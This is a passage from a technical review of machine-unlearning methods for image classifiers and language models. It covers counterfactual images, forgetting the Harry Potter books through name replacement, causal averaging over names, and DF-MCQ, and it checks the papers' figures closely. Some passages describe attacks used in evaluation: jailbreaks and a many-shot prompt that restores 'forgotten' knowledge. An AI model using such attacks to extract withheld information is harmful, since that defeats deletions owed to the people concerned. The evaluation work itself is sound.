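The swaps happen in the grid of features partway through the network, and only the later layers process the edited version, so the result is not a viewable picture. Chen and colleagues nevertheless write the altered image as X + δ, the original photograph plus a small change.

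For tables of personal records, they use a different generator, C-CHVAE. It searches for a realistic record that is close to the forgotten one but that the model classifies differently. It does this with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data.

### Four losses

The original model acts as the teacher, and the student starts as a copy of it. The student's training minimises

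L = L_r + α · L_f + β · L_CB + γ · L_CE

where L_f and L_CB handle forgetting, and L_r and L_CE protect the retained data. For one CIFAR-100 experiment Chen and colleagues give the weights as α = 0.6, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.2. (This makes β a third of α, which is not among the ratios they list as having tried.)

The main forget loss is

L_f = Σ_forget KL( original(altered image) ‖ student(forgotten image) )

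The original model stays fixed, so the target does not change during training. If the original model gives the altered rabbit image probabilities of 0.6 for hamster and 0.2 for mouse, the student should give the real rabbit image the same probabilities.

Two images can produce the same output from quite different internal representations, so Chen and colleagues add a contrastive loss. For one forgotten image it is

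L_CB = −(1/n) · ln[ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity (the dot product) between the student's representations of the forgotten image and its altered version. Each s⁻ is the similarity between the forgotten image and one of n retained images that the original model puts in a different class. The temperature τ works as it does in CLReg.

If the rabbit has a similarity of 0 to each of two retained images and 1 to its altered version, and the temperature is 1, the fraction inside the logarithm is 2.72/4.72, or 0.58. Its negative logarithm is 0.55, and dividing by two gives a loss of about 0.28. Raising the similarity to the altered version to 2 increases the fraction to 0.79 and lowers the loss to 0.12. Training can therefore reduce the loss by moving the rabbit toward its altered version.

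The division by n makes the loss sensitive to how many retained images it includes. If the first case had 100 retained images instead of two, the loss would drop from 0.28 to 0.04. The same β would then give the contrastive term much less influence.

Chen and colleagues argue that this loss hardly disturbs the retained data. They derive the gradient on a retained image's representation as

exp(s⁻/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) · ξ/τ

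where ξ is the forgotten image's representation. (The formula omits the factor 1/n, which would make the gradient smaller still.) Ordinary training already gives images from different classes low similarity, they reason, so the fraction should be small.

The argument is weakest for the retained images that most resemble the forgotten ones. In the worked example, the fraction is 0.21 for each retained image when s⁺ is 1. If one of them is a hamster that resembles the rabbit as much as the altered image does, its fraction doubles to 0.42. When the altered rabbit is classified as a hamster, the loss draws the rabbit toward this artificial hamster but still pushes it away from real ones. However, the work on dimensional alignment found that a retrained model mixes forgotten images in with similar retained ones.

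*Forgetting Has Neighbors* reports that common unlearning methods can appear close to retraining on average but make large errors on particular retained or test images, mostly those near the forget set in representation space. Further training on retained data reduces these errors, but a target that differs from retraining can still spread them.

The retain loss L_r is meant to break links between animals and their backgrounds. If most of the rabbits left in the training set sit on grass, for example, the model may start to treat grass as evidence of a rabbit. Chen and colleagues try to prevent this by altering the retained images too. They compute how strongly each pixel affects the original model's loss, and treat the half with the strongest effect as the animal and the rest as background. They then replace the background with an average of other backgrounds, and add an average of the animal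 parts of images from related classes at 0.2 of full strength. L_r is the KL divergence from the original model's prediction on this composite to the student's. They alter the images in L_f in the same way.

Splitting every picture in half is crude, since a rabbit that fills a tenth of the frame still gets half the pixels. The last term, L_CE, is ordinary cross-entropy on the retained images with their true labels, which keeps the model fitted to unaltered photographs.

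### What the experiments found

In the clearest comparison, 20 whole classes are deleted at random and each method gets one pass of training. The table shows accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species. SISA trains separate models on separate pieces of the data, then retrains only the models whose pieces contained deleted examples.

| Method | CIFAR-100, retained | CIFAR-100, forgotten | CUB-200, retained | CUB-200, forgotten |
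|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 78.2% | 0% | 82.3% | 0% |
| Altered images (2024) | 76.8% | 5.6% | 79.9% | 7.3% |
| SISA | 76.1% | 5.6% | 78.7% | 7.1% |
| Nearest wrong label (2023) | 75.2% | 6.1% | 76.5% | 8.6% |
| SCRUB | 74.9% | 6.3% | 78.6% | 8.2% |
| Incompetent teacher | 72.3% | 6.9% | 75.9% | 9.2% |

The altered images gave the best retained accuracy in both columns, but the margins are small. Chen and colleagues report that their method beats SCRUB by 3% on retained data and 13% on forgotten data in the CIFAR-100 test. These are relative differences, equal to 1.9 and 0.7 percentage points, and the retained accuracies vary by about 2.3 points across five random choices of classes.

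They also say that their method surpasses every baseline, but in the table SISA ties it on forgotten accuracy for CIFAR-100 and does slightly better for CUB-200. SISA's numbers are also odd. Models retrained without any images of a class should almost never predict that class, so a score of 5.6% suggests that SISA was not run to completion. They attribute SCRUB's weaker results to its assigning forgotten images to random classes, but SCRUB does not choose a replacement class.

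The advantage was much larger when Chen and colleagues deleted only some of the rabbits. When they removed 60%, SCRUB misclassified 72% of the remaining rabbits, while the new method misclassified 33%. This test is demanding for a method that uses altered images, because L_f trains the model to classify more than half of the rabbits as other animals, and the retain losses have to keep the rest recognisable. The retain losses probably account for much of the advantage, but the experiment doesn't isolate their effect.

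Chen and colleagues also tested their method on personal records. They supposed that 30% of the women in two datasets had asked for deletion, then divided the rate at which the model gave women a favourable prediction by the rate for men. On the Adult dataset, where the favourable prediction is a high salary, the ratio was 0.89 after retraining, 0.85 with their method, and between 0.73 and 0.77 with four general unlearning methods. But L_r treats sex as part of the "background" and averages it out, so the altered records may have contributed little to this result too.

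Chen and colleagues define their membership score as the number of forgotten examples that an attack correctly identifies as forgotten. By that definition, higher scores should be better, but they treat lower scores as better, and the retrained model scores 0.02 on Adult. The numbers make sense only if the score is the share of forgotten examples that the attack still classifies as training data.

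On that reading, both forget losses get some support from an ablation on CIFAR-100, an experiment that removes parts of the method to see what each contributes. With a random 10% of the training images deleted, the full method reached 90% accuracy on retained images and a membership score of 0.02. With only L_f and L_r, accuracy was 80% and the membership score was 0.09. With only the contrastive loss and L_r, they were 76% and 0.03, so the contrastive loss seems to contribute more to forgetting than L_f does.

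The run without either forget loss had the lowest retained accuracy in the table, 73%, which is hard to explain. The student started as a copy of the original model and was trained only to imitate that model on retained images and give them their true labels, so its retained accuracy should have been at least as high as in any other run. Adding the two forget losses raised it to 90%. Something besides the trade-off between forgetting and retaining must have affected these runs, so it is risky to read each row as the contribution of one loss.

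### Can the original model's boundary replace retraining?

The generator stops as soon as the classifier's prediction changes. An altered rabbit image may therefore lie just past the decision boundary, where the original model still gives "rabbit" almost as much probability as "hamster". A model retrained without rabbits would give "rabbit" almost no probability.

In an invented example, the original model gives the altered photograph 0.45 for hamster, 0.40 for rabbit, 0.08 for mouse, 0.05 for squirrel and 0.02 for eagle. The retrained model in the earlier example gave the four classes other than rabbit 0.45, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05, in the same order. The KL divergence from the retrained prediction to this target is 0.72, of which 0.51 comes from the probability left on "rabbit". Removing that probability and rescaling the others would cut the divergence to 0.21. A swap can move the image further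 past the decision boundary than necessary, leaving less probability on "rabbit", but the search is designed to make as few changes as possible.

Some evidence also suggests that a retrained model's decision boundaries lie elsewhere. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, tested whether unlearned models confuse a forgotten class with the same neighbouring class as retrained models do. After removing automobiles from CIFAR-10, they trained a simple classifier on each model's raw "truck" score to separate trucks from other retained images, then counted how many automobiles it classified as trucks.

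The figure was 90% for retrained models, 77% after further training on retained images, 22% for the 2023 boundary method and 10% for SCRUB. Most of these methods had reduced accuracy on forgotten classes to zero, so the usual test would not have detected the difference. Anyone who knows how a retrained model behaves could use the difference to infer that the unlearned model had once trained on automobiles.

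This is a poor result for a method that explicitly relabels images according to the nearest boundary. It is only indirect evidence against Chen and colleagues' 2024 method, which was not in the comparison and uses a more careful edit and a full distribution.

The same experiments cast doubt on the rescaled predictions that Seo and colleagues use as output targets. Retrained models favoured similar classes more strongly than the rescaled predictions did. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues correct for this with

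target(y) ∝ rescaled(y) · exp(β · s_y)

where s_y measures how similar class y is to the forgotten one, judging by the original model's final-layer weights, and β now sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the rescaled prediction for an automobile is 0.60 truck, 0.25 ship and 0.15 aeroplane, with similarities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. At β = 2 the truck's share rises to 0.86. They prove that a small enough positive β brings the target closer to the retrained model whenever that model leans further toward similar classes than the rescaled prediction does.

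In their tests on CIFAR-10, the match with the neighbouring class rose from 47% at β = 0 to 82% at β = 10, the value they used throughout. At β = 20 it reached 99%, but accuracy on the retained classes fell from 94% to 78%. (Their main comparison gives 96% for β = 10, so the two sets of figures probably cover different classes.)

They also tried similarities specific to each image, but one set for the whole class matched retraining better. If that holds generally, building an altered version of every photograph is unnecessary. The rabbit experiment suggests otherwise, since altered images predicted the retrained model's choice far more often than always guessing "hamster" did. The results may differ because automobiles have one obvious neighbour in CIFAR-10, whereas rabbits have several in CIFAR-100.

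Altered images have a more basic problem when the forget set is a random sample of photographs. A retrained model still recognises most of these photographs, as the experiment with trucks showed. In *AMUN*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2025) found that a retrained model correctly classified 94.5% of a random tenth of CIFAR-10, though with less confidence than the images it had trained on. An altered image is made to have a different class, so it is the wrong target for about 94 of every 100 forgotten photographs. Chen and colleagues tested random deletion of 20% and 40% of the data, but they measured accuracy only on the retained images, which would not reveal this error.

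The mismatch can be severe with the 2023 boundary method. When the forget set was a random half of CIFAR-10, the model's test accuracy fell to 50%, compared with 92% for a retrained model. When the forget set was a random tenth, the model still classified 99% of the images it was meant to forget correctly, so it had hardly forgotten them.

For each forgotten image, *AMUN* searches for the smallest change that makes the original model predict another class, doubling the permitted change until one works. It then trains the model on both the altered image, labelled with that class, and the forgotten image, with its correct label. Because the two images are almost identical but have different labels, the decision boundary has to pass between them, which lowers the model's confidence on the forgotten image without necessarily changing its prediction.

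After a random tenth of CIFAR-10 was deleted, the resulting model correctly classified 95.5% of the forgotten images and 93.5% of test images, both within a percentage point of retraining. A strong membership attack did no better than chance. Putting the wrong label on the forgotten image itself, as the 2023 method does, reduced test accuracy much more. For random deletion, the altered image therefore seems more useful as an extra training example than as a reference.

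Other methods do not use the original model's boundary. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) builds its reference distributions from labelled images that were never in the training set. The local teacher in *Forgetting Has Neighbors* learns from retained images close to the forgotten ones. Both methods can assign a forgotten cat image to the class "cat", which the generator does not allow.

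An unlearned classifier should also have low confidence on forgotten images. The 2023 boundary study found that a retrained model places most images of a forgotten class at the edges of other classes, where its predictions are uncertain. *Source-Free Class Relearning* finds a similar pattern in unlearned classifiers, which assign forgotten images to retained classes with much less confidence than they assign images that belong there. Its attack exploits this by using synthetic images with low-confidence predictions as stand-ins for the missing class. Since a retrained model is also uncertain about forgotten images, low confidence alone does not show that unlearning has failed.

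### Counterfactual data without an altered forget image

A method can use the word "counterfactual" without editing the forgotten image at all. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CaMU*, describe their counterfactual data as a product of both the forgotten and the retained data. Their algorithm takes almost nothing from the forgotten image. To forget a photograph of an aeroplane, it

1. picks a retained photograph at random, perhaps of a frog;
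2. adds a random number between 0 and 1 to every pixel;
3. gives the noisy frog a random label other than "aeroplane", perhaps "truck".

Only the label "aeroplane" comes from the forgotten example, and the algorithm uses it only to exclude that class.

Training then alternates between two objectives. One pulls the aeroplane's representation toward that of the noisy frog and keeps the clean frog's representation close to the original model's. The other trains the model to classify the aeroplane as a truck and the clean frog as a frog. Both use equal numbers of retained and forgotten photographs. The current model computes the noisy frog's representation, so this target changes during training, unlike the fixed prediction in Chen and colleagues' L_f.

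For the outputs, this is random labelling and has the weaknesses described earlier. The target representation is also unrelated to the aeroplane, but matching to many random frogs, trucks and dogs does pull the forgotten images into the region that retained images occupy.

CaMU removed whole classes well. When Shen and colleagues deleted the first class of CIFAR-10, accuracy on it fell to zero, and accuracy on the other classes was 87.2%, almost the same as the retrained model's 87.0%. CaMU took 42 seconds, compared with 764 for retraining. They claim the highest retained accuracy on all four of their datasets, but on CIFAR-100 CaMU's 56.5% was below the incompetent teacher's 59.5% and the retrained model's 61.1%. However, the incompetent teacher left 22% accuracy on the forgotten class, while CaMU left none.

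Random deletion was less successful. With a tenth of CIFAR-100 removed, the retrained model correctly classified 66.8% of retained images and 55.4% of forgotten ones, a gap of 11.4 points. The CaMU model correctly classified 62.8% and 60.9%, a gap of 1.9 points, so it treated the two sets almost alike. Most of the small loss in accuracy was on the retained images.

An ablation shows that the counterfactual data matters for class removal. Using it reduced accuracy on the deleted class from 4.2% to zero for CIFAR-10 and from 77% to zero for handwritten digits. But Shen and colleagues removed the noisy images and the random labels together. Random labels alone could explain the drop, so the experiment does not show whether matching the noisy image's representation helped.

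The two 2024 methods also differ in speed. CaMU makes its counterfactual data with one addition per pixel, whereas the generator in *Making Heads or Tails* took 1.15 seconds per bird photograph. At that rate, altering the 10,000 training images in 20 CIFAR-100 classes would take more than three hours. CIFAR's much smaller images should take less time, but Shen and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 from scratch in 14 minutes. On a dataset this small, finding good references could easily take longer than the retraining it is meant to avoid.

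## Matching language-model predictions to text with the names replaced

If "Harry Potter studies" becomes "Jon studies", a language model is less likely to continue with "magic", so its new prediction can serve as the reference for the original sentence. Eldan and Russinovich used this idea in 2023 to make Llama2-7b forget the Harry Potter books. In *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave the method a causal interpretation and averaged the predictions over many replacement names instead of using a single generic one.

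### Finding a generic word

At each position in the books, Eldan and Russinovich want to find the "generic prediction", the word that a model not trained on the books would have predicted. They combine two estimates of it.

The first estimate comes from training the model further on the material it should forget. This material contained 2.1 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from the novels and another million from computer-written discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them. After three passes through it, the "reinforced model" brings up the books with almost no prompting. It continues "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione, for example. Words that gained score during this extra training probably have some connection to the books, so the method pushes them down:

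v_generic = v_baseline − α · ReLU( v_reinforced − v_baseline )

Each v contains the logits, the raw scores a model gives to every possible next word before converting them into probabilities. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

Suppose the baseline model gives "Ron" a logit of 10 and "her" a logit of 7, and the reinforced model gives them 13 and 7. With α = 2, the score for "Ron" becomes 10 − 2 × 3 = 4, while "her" stays at 7 and becomes the generic prediction. In practice α was 5, which would put "Ron" at −5. Without the ReLU, a word's score could rise just because the reinforced model gives it a lower logit. If "her" had dropped to 5 in the reinforced model, the formula would have raised its score from 7 to 11.

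The formula can fail when two book-related words are both plausible completions. In a sentence where Harry goes to find a friend, the baseline model might rank "Ron" above "Hermione", and the reinforced model, which has learned the plot better, might reverse the order. The formula then lowers only "Hermione", which makes "Ron" more likely. It also fails when a book-related word is already so probable that extra training hardly changes its score. Used alone, this estimate had no effect on prompts as simple as "Harry Potter's best friends are".

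The second estimate uses a dictionary of about 1,500 "anchor terms", which are expressions peculiar to the books, each paired with a generic replacement. OpenAI's GPT-4 produced the entries from random passages. Hogwarts becomes "Mystic Academy", Quidditch becomes "Skyball" and Harry becomes "Jon". The original model then predicts each next word of the translated passage.

Eldan and Russinovich combine the estimates by using the predictions on the translated text as v_baseline, while the reinforced model is run on the untranslated text. The word with the highest resulting score becomes the training label, and the forget loss is cross-entropy on that label. As in the 2023 boundary method for images, the target is a single label rather than a full distribution.

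### Training on the original text

During training, the model reads the original text, names included, and learns to predict the generic labels. To break the link between "Harry Potter" and "Hogwarts", the names must stay in the input while the words that follow them change. Renaming Harry to Jon inside the model would be simpler, but it would let anyone ask about Jon and translate the answer back. In one passage about a search for a magical cup, the label for "Harry" is "Jack", and the label for "wands" in "They directed their wands" is "gaze".

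Translating the names can make the training labels inconsistent with the original text. In the sentence "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", the dictionary changes both names to Jon, so the original model predicts "Jon" as the last word. Training on the untranslated sentence with this label teaches the model that a character called Harry introduces himself as Jon. Models trained this way wrote inconsistent text.

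Eldan and Russinovich patched the problem with two rules. An anchor term counts toward the loss only the first time it appears in a block of 512 tokens, and the method lowers the scores of replacement names whose originals have already appeared. The first rule removes a lot of training signal, because the main characters' names recur constantly and most of those occurrences now have no target.

### What the model still knew

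About 150 training steps were enough. The table shows two measures of familiarity with the books, followed by seven general tests of science, reading and common sense.

| Measure | Before | After 20 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (completions) | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity (probabilities) | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.006 |
| ARC-challenge | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.414 |
| ARC-easy | 0.744 | 0.746 | 0.724 |
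| BoolQ | 0.807 | 0.802 | 0.796 |
| HellaSwag | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.557 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.338 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
| PIQA | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.760 |
| WinoGrande | 0.663 | 0.676 | 0.657 |

For the first measure, GPT-4 graded the model's continuations of 300 prompts, counting details unique to the books five times as much as general references to wizards. The second measure added up the probabilities of book-related next words on 30 prompts. Both measures fell by more than 97%, and no score for general ability fell by more than 0.026.

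Name replacement without the reinforced model reached the same familiarity, but benchmark scores fell further, to 0.61 on WinoGrande and 0.54 on HellaSwag. The reinforced model therefore seems to have helped mainly by limiting damage to other abilities.

Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks, such as "Hogwarts" in a list of fictional schools, and released the model so that others could look for more. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) did so in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. They suspected that the familiarity score favored the method, because a model scores high only by writing book-specific words, which the training had taught it to avoid.

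Results on trivia questions supported this suspicion. The unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short-answer questions about the books, and almost as well on two-choice questions. A linear probe on its internal representations identified the right answers to easy questions as accurately as a probe on the original model. After fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the books' text, the model's familiarity score was close to the original's.

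The training did have some general effect. Lynch and colleagues found that familiarity stayed below the original model's when they translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, and that jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) raised it only modestly. The training also did harm that the general tests missed, reducing familiarity with four of five related subjects, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films.

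A better reference might not have fixed the trivia result. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught small language models invented facts, then used KL divergence to pull the models back toward the predictions they had made before learning those facts. Name replacement can only approximate such a reference. This method and a related one that edits the weights were about twice as close to a retrained model as gradient ascent and NPO (negative preference optimisation, a bounded variant of gradient ascent). But when Yang and Yeung rephrased the facts, between 77% and 87% of the models trained with KL, gradient ascent or NPO still retained them. Training had mostly suppressed the phrasings used in the loss. A model trained to continue sentences from a novel could likewise keep its answers to trivia questions.

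Nobody has retrained Llama2-7b without the books, so the usual standard of comparison is missing. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison for a model built with deletion in mind. The model stores its knowledge of the books in a component called a "sink", and with the sink switched off, its loss on the books matches that of a model retrained without them. The developer has to build the sink in during training, so this method does not help with existing models.

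### Facts about a person as a confounder

Liu and colleagues define a narrower task, which they call targeted unlearning. Given a person and a document such as that person's Wikipedia page, the model should forget the facts about the person and keep everything else on the page. Their running example is Wilhelm Wattenbach, a German historian born in Rantzau. After unlearning, the model should no longer be able to give his birthplace but should still be able to state that Rantzau is in Holstein. Name replacement suits this task because it leaves the other names on the page unchanged.

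The causal model has three variables. X is the text so far, Y is the next word, and E stands for the facts about Wattenbach. These facts influence the text; a biography gives 1819 as his year of birth because he was born then. They also influence the next word, which is "Rantzau" because he was born there. E is therefore a confounder, a variable that influences two others and makes them correlated even where neither causes the other. Unlearning should remove the correlation that E creates and keep the text's direct influence on the next word.

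An ordinary prediction weighs each possible biography e by its probability given the text:

p(Y | X = x) = Σ_e p(Y | X = x, E = e) · p(E = e | X = x)

Causal theory offers another prediction, written with "do", for the case where someone sets the text from outside:

p(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_e p(Y | X = x, E = e) · p(E = e)

The two predictions differ only in the last factor. Text that someone sets by hand is not evidence about Wattenbach's life, so each possible biography keeps its prior weight. Liu and colleagues use the second prediction as the teacher.

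A trained model knows only one biography of Wattenbach, so they borrow the others from other people, giving each an equal weight:

1. Replace "Wilhelm Wattenbach" in the text with another name, such as "Paul Marston".
2. Ask the original model to complete a passage about Paul Marston, and record its probabilities for the next word.
3. Move any probability on Marston's name to Wattenbach's name.
4. Repeat with other names and average the distributions.
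5. Train the student on the original text to minimise KL(average ‖ student) at every position.

The standard version averages predictions across 20 replacement names that GPT-4 made up, because little-known names worked better than famous ones. It uses no retain loss or retained data. Training took less than ten minutes per model on average.

The instruction in step 2 helps because the renamed text can contradict itself. It may still describe Paul Marston as a Berlin history professor, and such details could lead the model back to Wattenbach.

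Step 3 prevents the "my name is Jon" problem. If the original model gives "Jon" a probability of 0.9 as the last word of the translated sentence, the teacher gives "Harry" that probability instead, so repeated names can stay in the loss. In a run without this step, Liu and colleagues replaced Dany Robin's name with "Donald Trump". When they asked the student for her birth name, it gave Donald Trump's.

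One of the causal argument's two assumptions is that each word is influenced by the text before it, not after it. In "Germany is the birth country of Wattenbach", however, the writer chose "Germany" because the sentence was going to end with Wattenbach. Liu and colleagues suggest rewriting such passages in the style of Wikipedia, where most sentences begin with their subject. The facts in the rewritten passages need not be true, since training on fictitious biographies removed about as much knowledge as training on the real pages.

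The argument also requires facts about everyone and everything else to stay fixed while Wattenbach's biography varies. But if one of the model's facts about Rantzau is that a historian named Wattenbach was born there, that fact can't stay fixed while his birthplace varies. This kind of overlap is probably small for an obscure scholar and large for a celebrity. The benchmark in the same paper leaves out very famous people because facts about them overlap with too many others to remove without damaging the model, and by that standard Harry Potter is a poor target for unlearning.

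### Results on real and fictitious people

The benchmark, WPU (Wikipedia Person Unlearning), covers 100 people whose Wikipedia pages get fewer than 2,000 views a month. It has 476 questions about them, all of which Llama2-7b-chat could answer before unlearning. It also has 1,826 "hard-retain" questions about other things connected to their pages, such as Rantzau, and 493 "general-retain" questions about well-known people.

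Liu and colleagues judge a model by five criteria. It should

- reveal nothing correct about the target;
- answer other questions correctly;
- write sensible responses;
- admit that it lacks the information instead of inventing some;
- keep the facts hidden when someone attacks it.

The table shows some of GPT-4's grades for responses about the forgotten people. The grades in the first two columns are on a scale from 0 to 1.

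| Method | Protects the facts | Response quality | Declines to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.90 | 0.01 | 69% |
| NPO | 0.93 | 0.16 | 32% |
| Instruction to forget | 0.88 | 0.85 | 88% |
| 2023 name replacement | 0.75 | 0.67 | 49% |
| Causal version, one name | 0.93 | 0.63 | 82% |
| Causal version, 20 names | 0.90 | 0.86 | 84% |

The last column needs some caution because GPT-4 counted 69% of gradient ascent's responses as admissions of ignorance, even though most were gibberish. The instruction to forget is only a prompt, with no training. It made the model refuse unrelated questions, and it failed under a "many-shot" attack, which puts up to 100 ordinary questions and answers about other people before the real question. In the setting with two people to forget, the attack lowered the prompt's unlearning score from 83 to 5 out of 100, while the 20-name model scored 86 without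 the attack and 87 with it.

The causal version clearly improves on plain name replacement. The comparison does not show that it beats the full 2023 method of Eldan and Russinovich, because the row for that method is a reimplementation without the reinforced model.

Liu and colleagues write that their model declined more than 90% of the questions, but the table shows 84%. The difference may be because their charts divide every score by the best method's, and 84% divided by 88% is 95%. In the table, the extra names improved the score for avoiding made-up answers by only two percentage points, though response quality rose a good deal. Liu and colleagues report a larger effect when the model had to forget just two people.

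They tested that case directly by varying the number of names, with 30 runs for each number. More names led to fewer invented answers and fewer runs with poor results. The student trained only on Wikipedia pages, yet it learned to decline questions.

### One replacement name or twenty

Averaging keeps what the individual predictions have in common and dilutes the rest. Suppose the original model is asked where each of 20 little-known people was born. For each person, it gives a probability of 0.6 to a different town and 0.1 to "I don't know". A teacher that used only one name would favor one town. In the average over all 20, each town has only 0.03, so "I don't know" becomes the most likely answer at 0.1. The towns still total 0.6, however, so a model that samples its answers from these probabilities would usually name a town.

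The second benchmark, TOFU, contains questions about fictitious authors that a model first learns through fine-tuning. Producing a retrained model is therefore cheap, and a statistical test can check whether the unlearned model's outputs are distinguishable from it. When the model had to forget a tenth of the authors, both causal versions did better on this test than every baseline, and most baselines, including plain name replacement, failed it. The version with one name came closer to the retrained model than the version with 20. (With 5% of the authors to forget, NPO did best, but it used retained data and left the model less useful.)

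The 20-name student gave similar probabilities to the true answer and to altered versions of it. The retrained model's probabilities differed more, even though it had never been trained on the true answer. Declining to answer therefore differs from what retraining would produce, at least on TOFU. The questions used to retrain the model all had definite answers, which may have made it more likely to guess.

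The evidence for the trade-off combines refusals measured on WPU with closeness to retraining measured on TOFU. WPU has no retrained model to compare against, because its facts come from pretraining. It is therefore unknown whether a chat model retrained without Wattenbach's page would invent a birthplace or say that it does not know.

Triantafillou and colleagues ask researchers to state precisely which problem they are solving, and the number of replacement names partly determines which one that is. Using one name is better for imitating a model that never saw the data. For a public chatbot, 20 names seem better, because a confident false statement about a real person can itself do harm.

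### Unlearning or obfuscation?

Even with 20 names, the student learns from facts that are false for the target. In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) argue that adding false facts only hides the true one. They picture a model's knowledge as a network with a link from Wattenbach to Rantzau. Obfuscation adds links from Wattenbach to other towns but leaves the first link in place, so the model may still give the true answer when a question rules out the other towns. After real unlearning, the model should be as uncertain about the answer as one trained without the fact.

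Their own method, DF-MCQ, generates 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about each person and trains the model to give every option the same probability. A second loss keeps its predictions about other people close to the original model's. They compared it with an extended form of name replacement on ten people from WPU, using Llama-3.1-8B.

| Measure | Original | Name replacement | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
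| Declines open questions about the target | 0% | 9% | 93% |
| Answers yes to true statements about the target | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| Answers yes to false statements about the target | 48% | 100% | 66% |
| Multiple choice about the target (chance is 20%) | 74% | 37% | 19% |
| Multiple choice about other facts on the page | 77% | 73% | 63% |

The multiple-choice result is the best evidence that knowledge remained after name replacement. Accuracy was well above chance, and for one pair of people it rose from 49% to 72%.

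The yes-or-no questions point to a different fault. If a model answers yes to every question about Wattenbach, its answers don't show which statements are true, but the odd pattern does show that someone has tampered with how the model handles the subject. DF-MCQ's answers carried slightly more information because it answered yes more often to true statements than to false ones, though with only 23 true statements in the test, that difference could be chance.

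False facts also spread after name replacement. For example, the model placed the village of Rantzau in New York State. Targeted unlearning should avoid this kind of damage.

The comparison favours DF-MCQ in some ways. DF-MCQ trains the model on multiple-choice questions, and the test is also multiple-choice. Sun and colleagues also adjusted its learning rate until the model refused to write about the target, so the 93% partly reflects that choice. DF-MCQ did more damage than name replacement to the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about other facts.

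Sun and colleagues' version of name replacement also differs from Liu and colleagues'. The teacher generates passages about unrelated people, and the student is trained on those passages with the target's name inserted. Sun and colleagues don't mention averaging over 20 names for the same text. Averaging seems to produce the refusals, so the 9% figure is weak evidence about the 20-name version. The multiple-choice test would be a good check on that version.

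Sun and colleagues concede that the two ideas have no clear boundary between them. With enough false facts, the distribution over answers would become flat, and the model might then fit it most easily by dropping the original link. Averaging over 20 names moves the distribution closer to flat.

Yoon and colleagues use "obfuscation" differently, for methods that make a model uninformative by lowering its confidence. That description fits DF-MCQ fairly well. They classify the 2023 Harry Potter method as knowledge editing. A flat distribution is also a questionable goal if the standard is a model trained without the fact, because the retrained model had strong preferences on TOFU.

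A high refusal rate is weak evidence of forgetting, because a model can learn to respond that it has no information and still pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question. *Unlearners Can Lie* therefore tests separately whether a model can identify what it has forgotten and whether its answers acknowledge this. The existing methods in its experiments failed at least one of these tests.

### Teachers that need no replacement names

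The 2023 method depends on distinctive names. Eldan and Russinovich warn that it may not suit textbooks and other non-fiction, where the material to forget may be an idea. Several newer methods also train a student to match a teacher, but they produce the teacher differently.

Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *DUET*, simply tell the teacher that it has unlearned the Harry Potter series and should respond as if it had never known it. The student, a copy of the same model, sees the question without this instruction and learns to match the teacher's logits:

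L = Σ_k ℓ( student's logit for word k, teacher's logit for word k )

The sum covers only the words with the highest teacher logits. The distance ℓ is a Huber loss, which grows more slowly than a squared difference when the gap is large, so a few extreme logits can't dominate training.

The method needs only questions, not answers or text from the books. For Harry Potter, Zhong and colleagues used 100 questions about the novels and 100 unrelated ones. Both sets share the same loss, so there is no λ to tune, because the instruction to forget should not change the answers to unrelated questions. But it may change some of them. In the WPU experiments, the same kind of instruction made Llama 2 refuse questions about other people, and a student trained on its answers also refused such questions.

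If the loss is restricted to the teacher's top words and "Ron" is not among them, the loss also does not directly lower the logit of "Ron". In the example Zhong and colleagues show, the book-related words still dropped out of the student's ten most likely words, and words such as "Unfortunately" replaced them.

*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) changes the teacher's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word affects a language model's next prediction. It divides the attention scores by a number greater than one, which spreads this influence more evenly and weakens specific associations. The teacher's predictions of factual words become much less certain, but it keeps most of its ability to predict words like "is" and "the". Because the method replaces no names, it could suit non-fiction better.

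Similar teachers are now used for unlearning in models that also take images as input. *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses the same KL loss toward a constructed target as Liu and colleagues, but adds a cross-entropy loss on retained data.

*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) addresses a weakness of teachers that are only instructed to act ignorant. If the student has already written "He was born in Rant", such a teacher may still complete the name with "zau". The method therefore sets the teacher's probability for the forgotten answer to zero and rescales the rest. If the teacher gives "zau" 0.7, the other continuations, which total 0.3, are scaled up to total 1. The student also trains on answers it has written itself, so the teacher can correct it partway through a leak. Name replacement trains on fixed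 documents, so the student doesn't learn to recover from its own partial leaks.

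## Training on invented answers and reasoning

Name replacement gives the model a target probability for every possible next word. Training on an invented answer, such as Beijing for Stephen King's birthplace, takes fewer resources. Ye and colleagues call this counterfactual tuning. It works on plain questions and answers, needs no distinctive names, and lets whoever writes the answers choose the model's new answers. But a single written answer carries much less information than a distribution and can't show that Beijing is only one guess among many.

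### Losses for an invented answer

In plain counterfactual tuning, the forget loss is ordinary cross-entropy on the invented answer:

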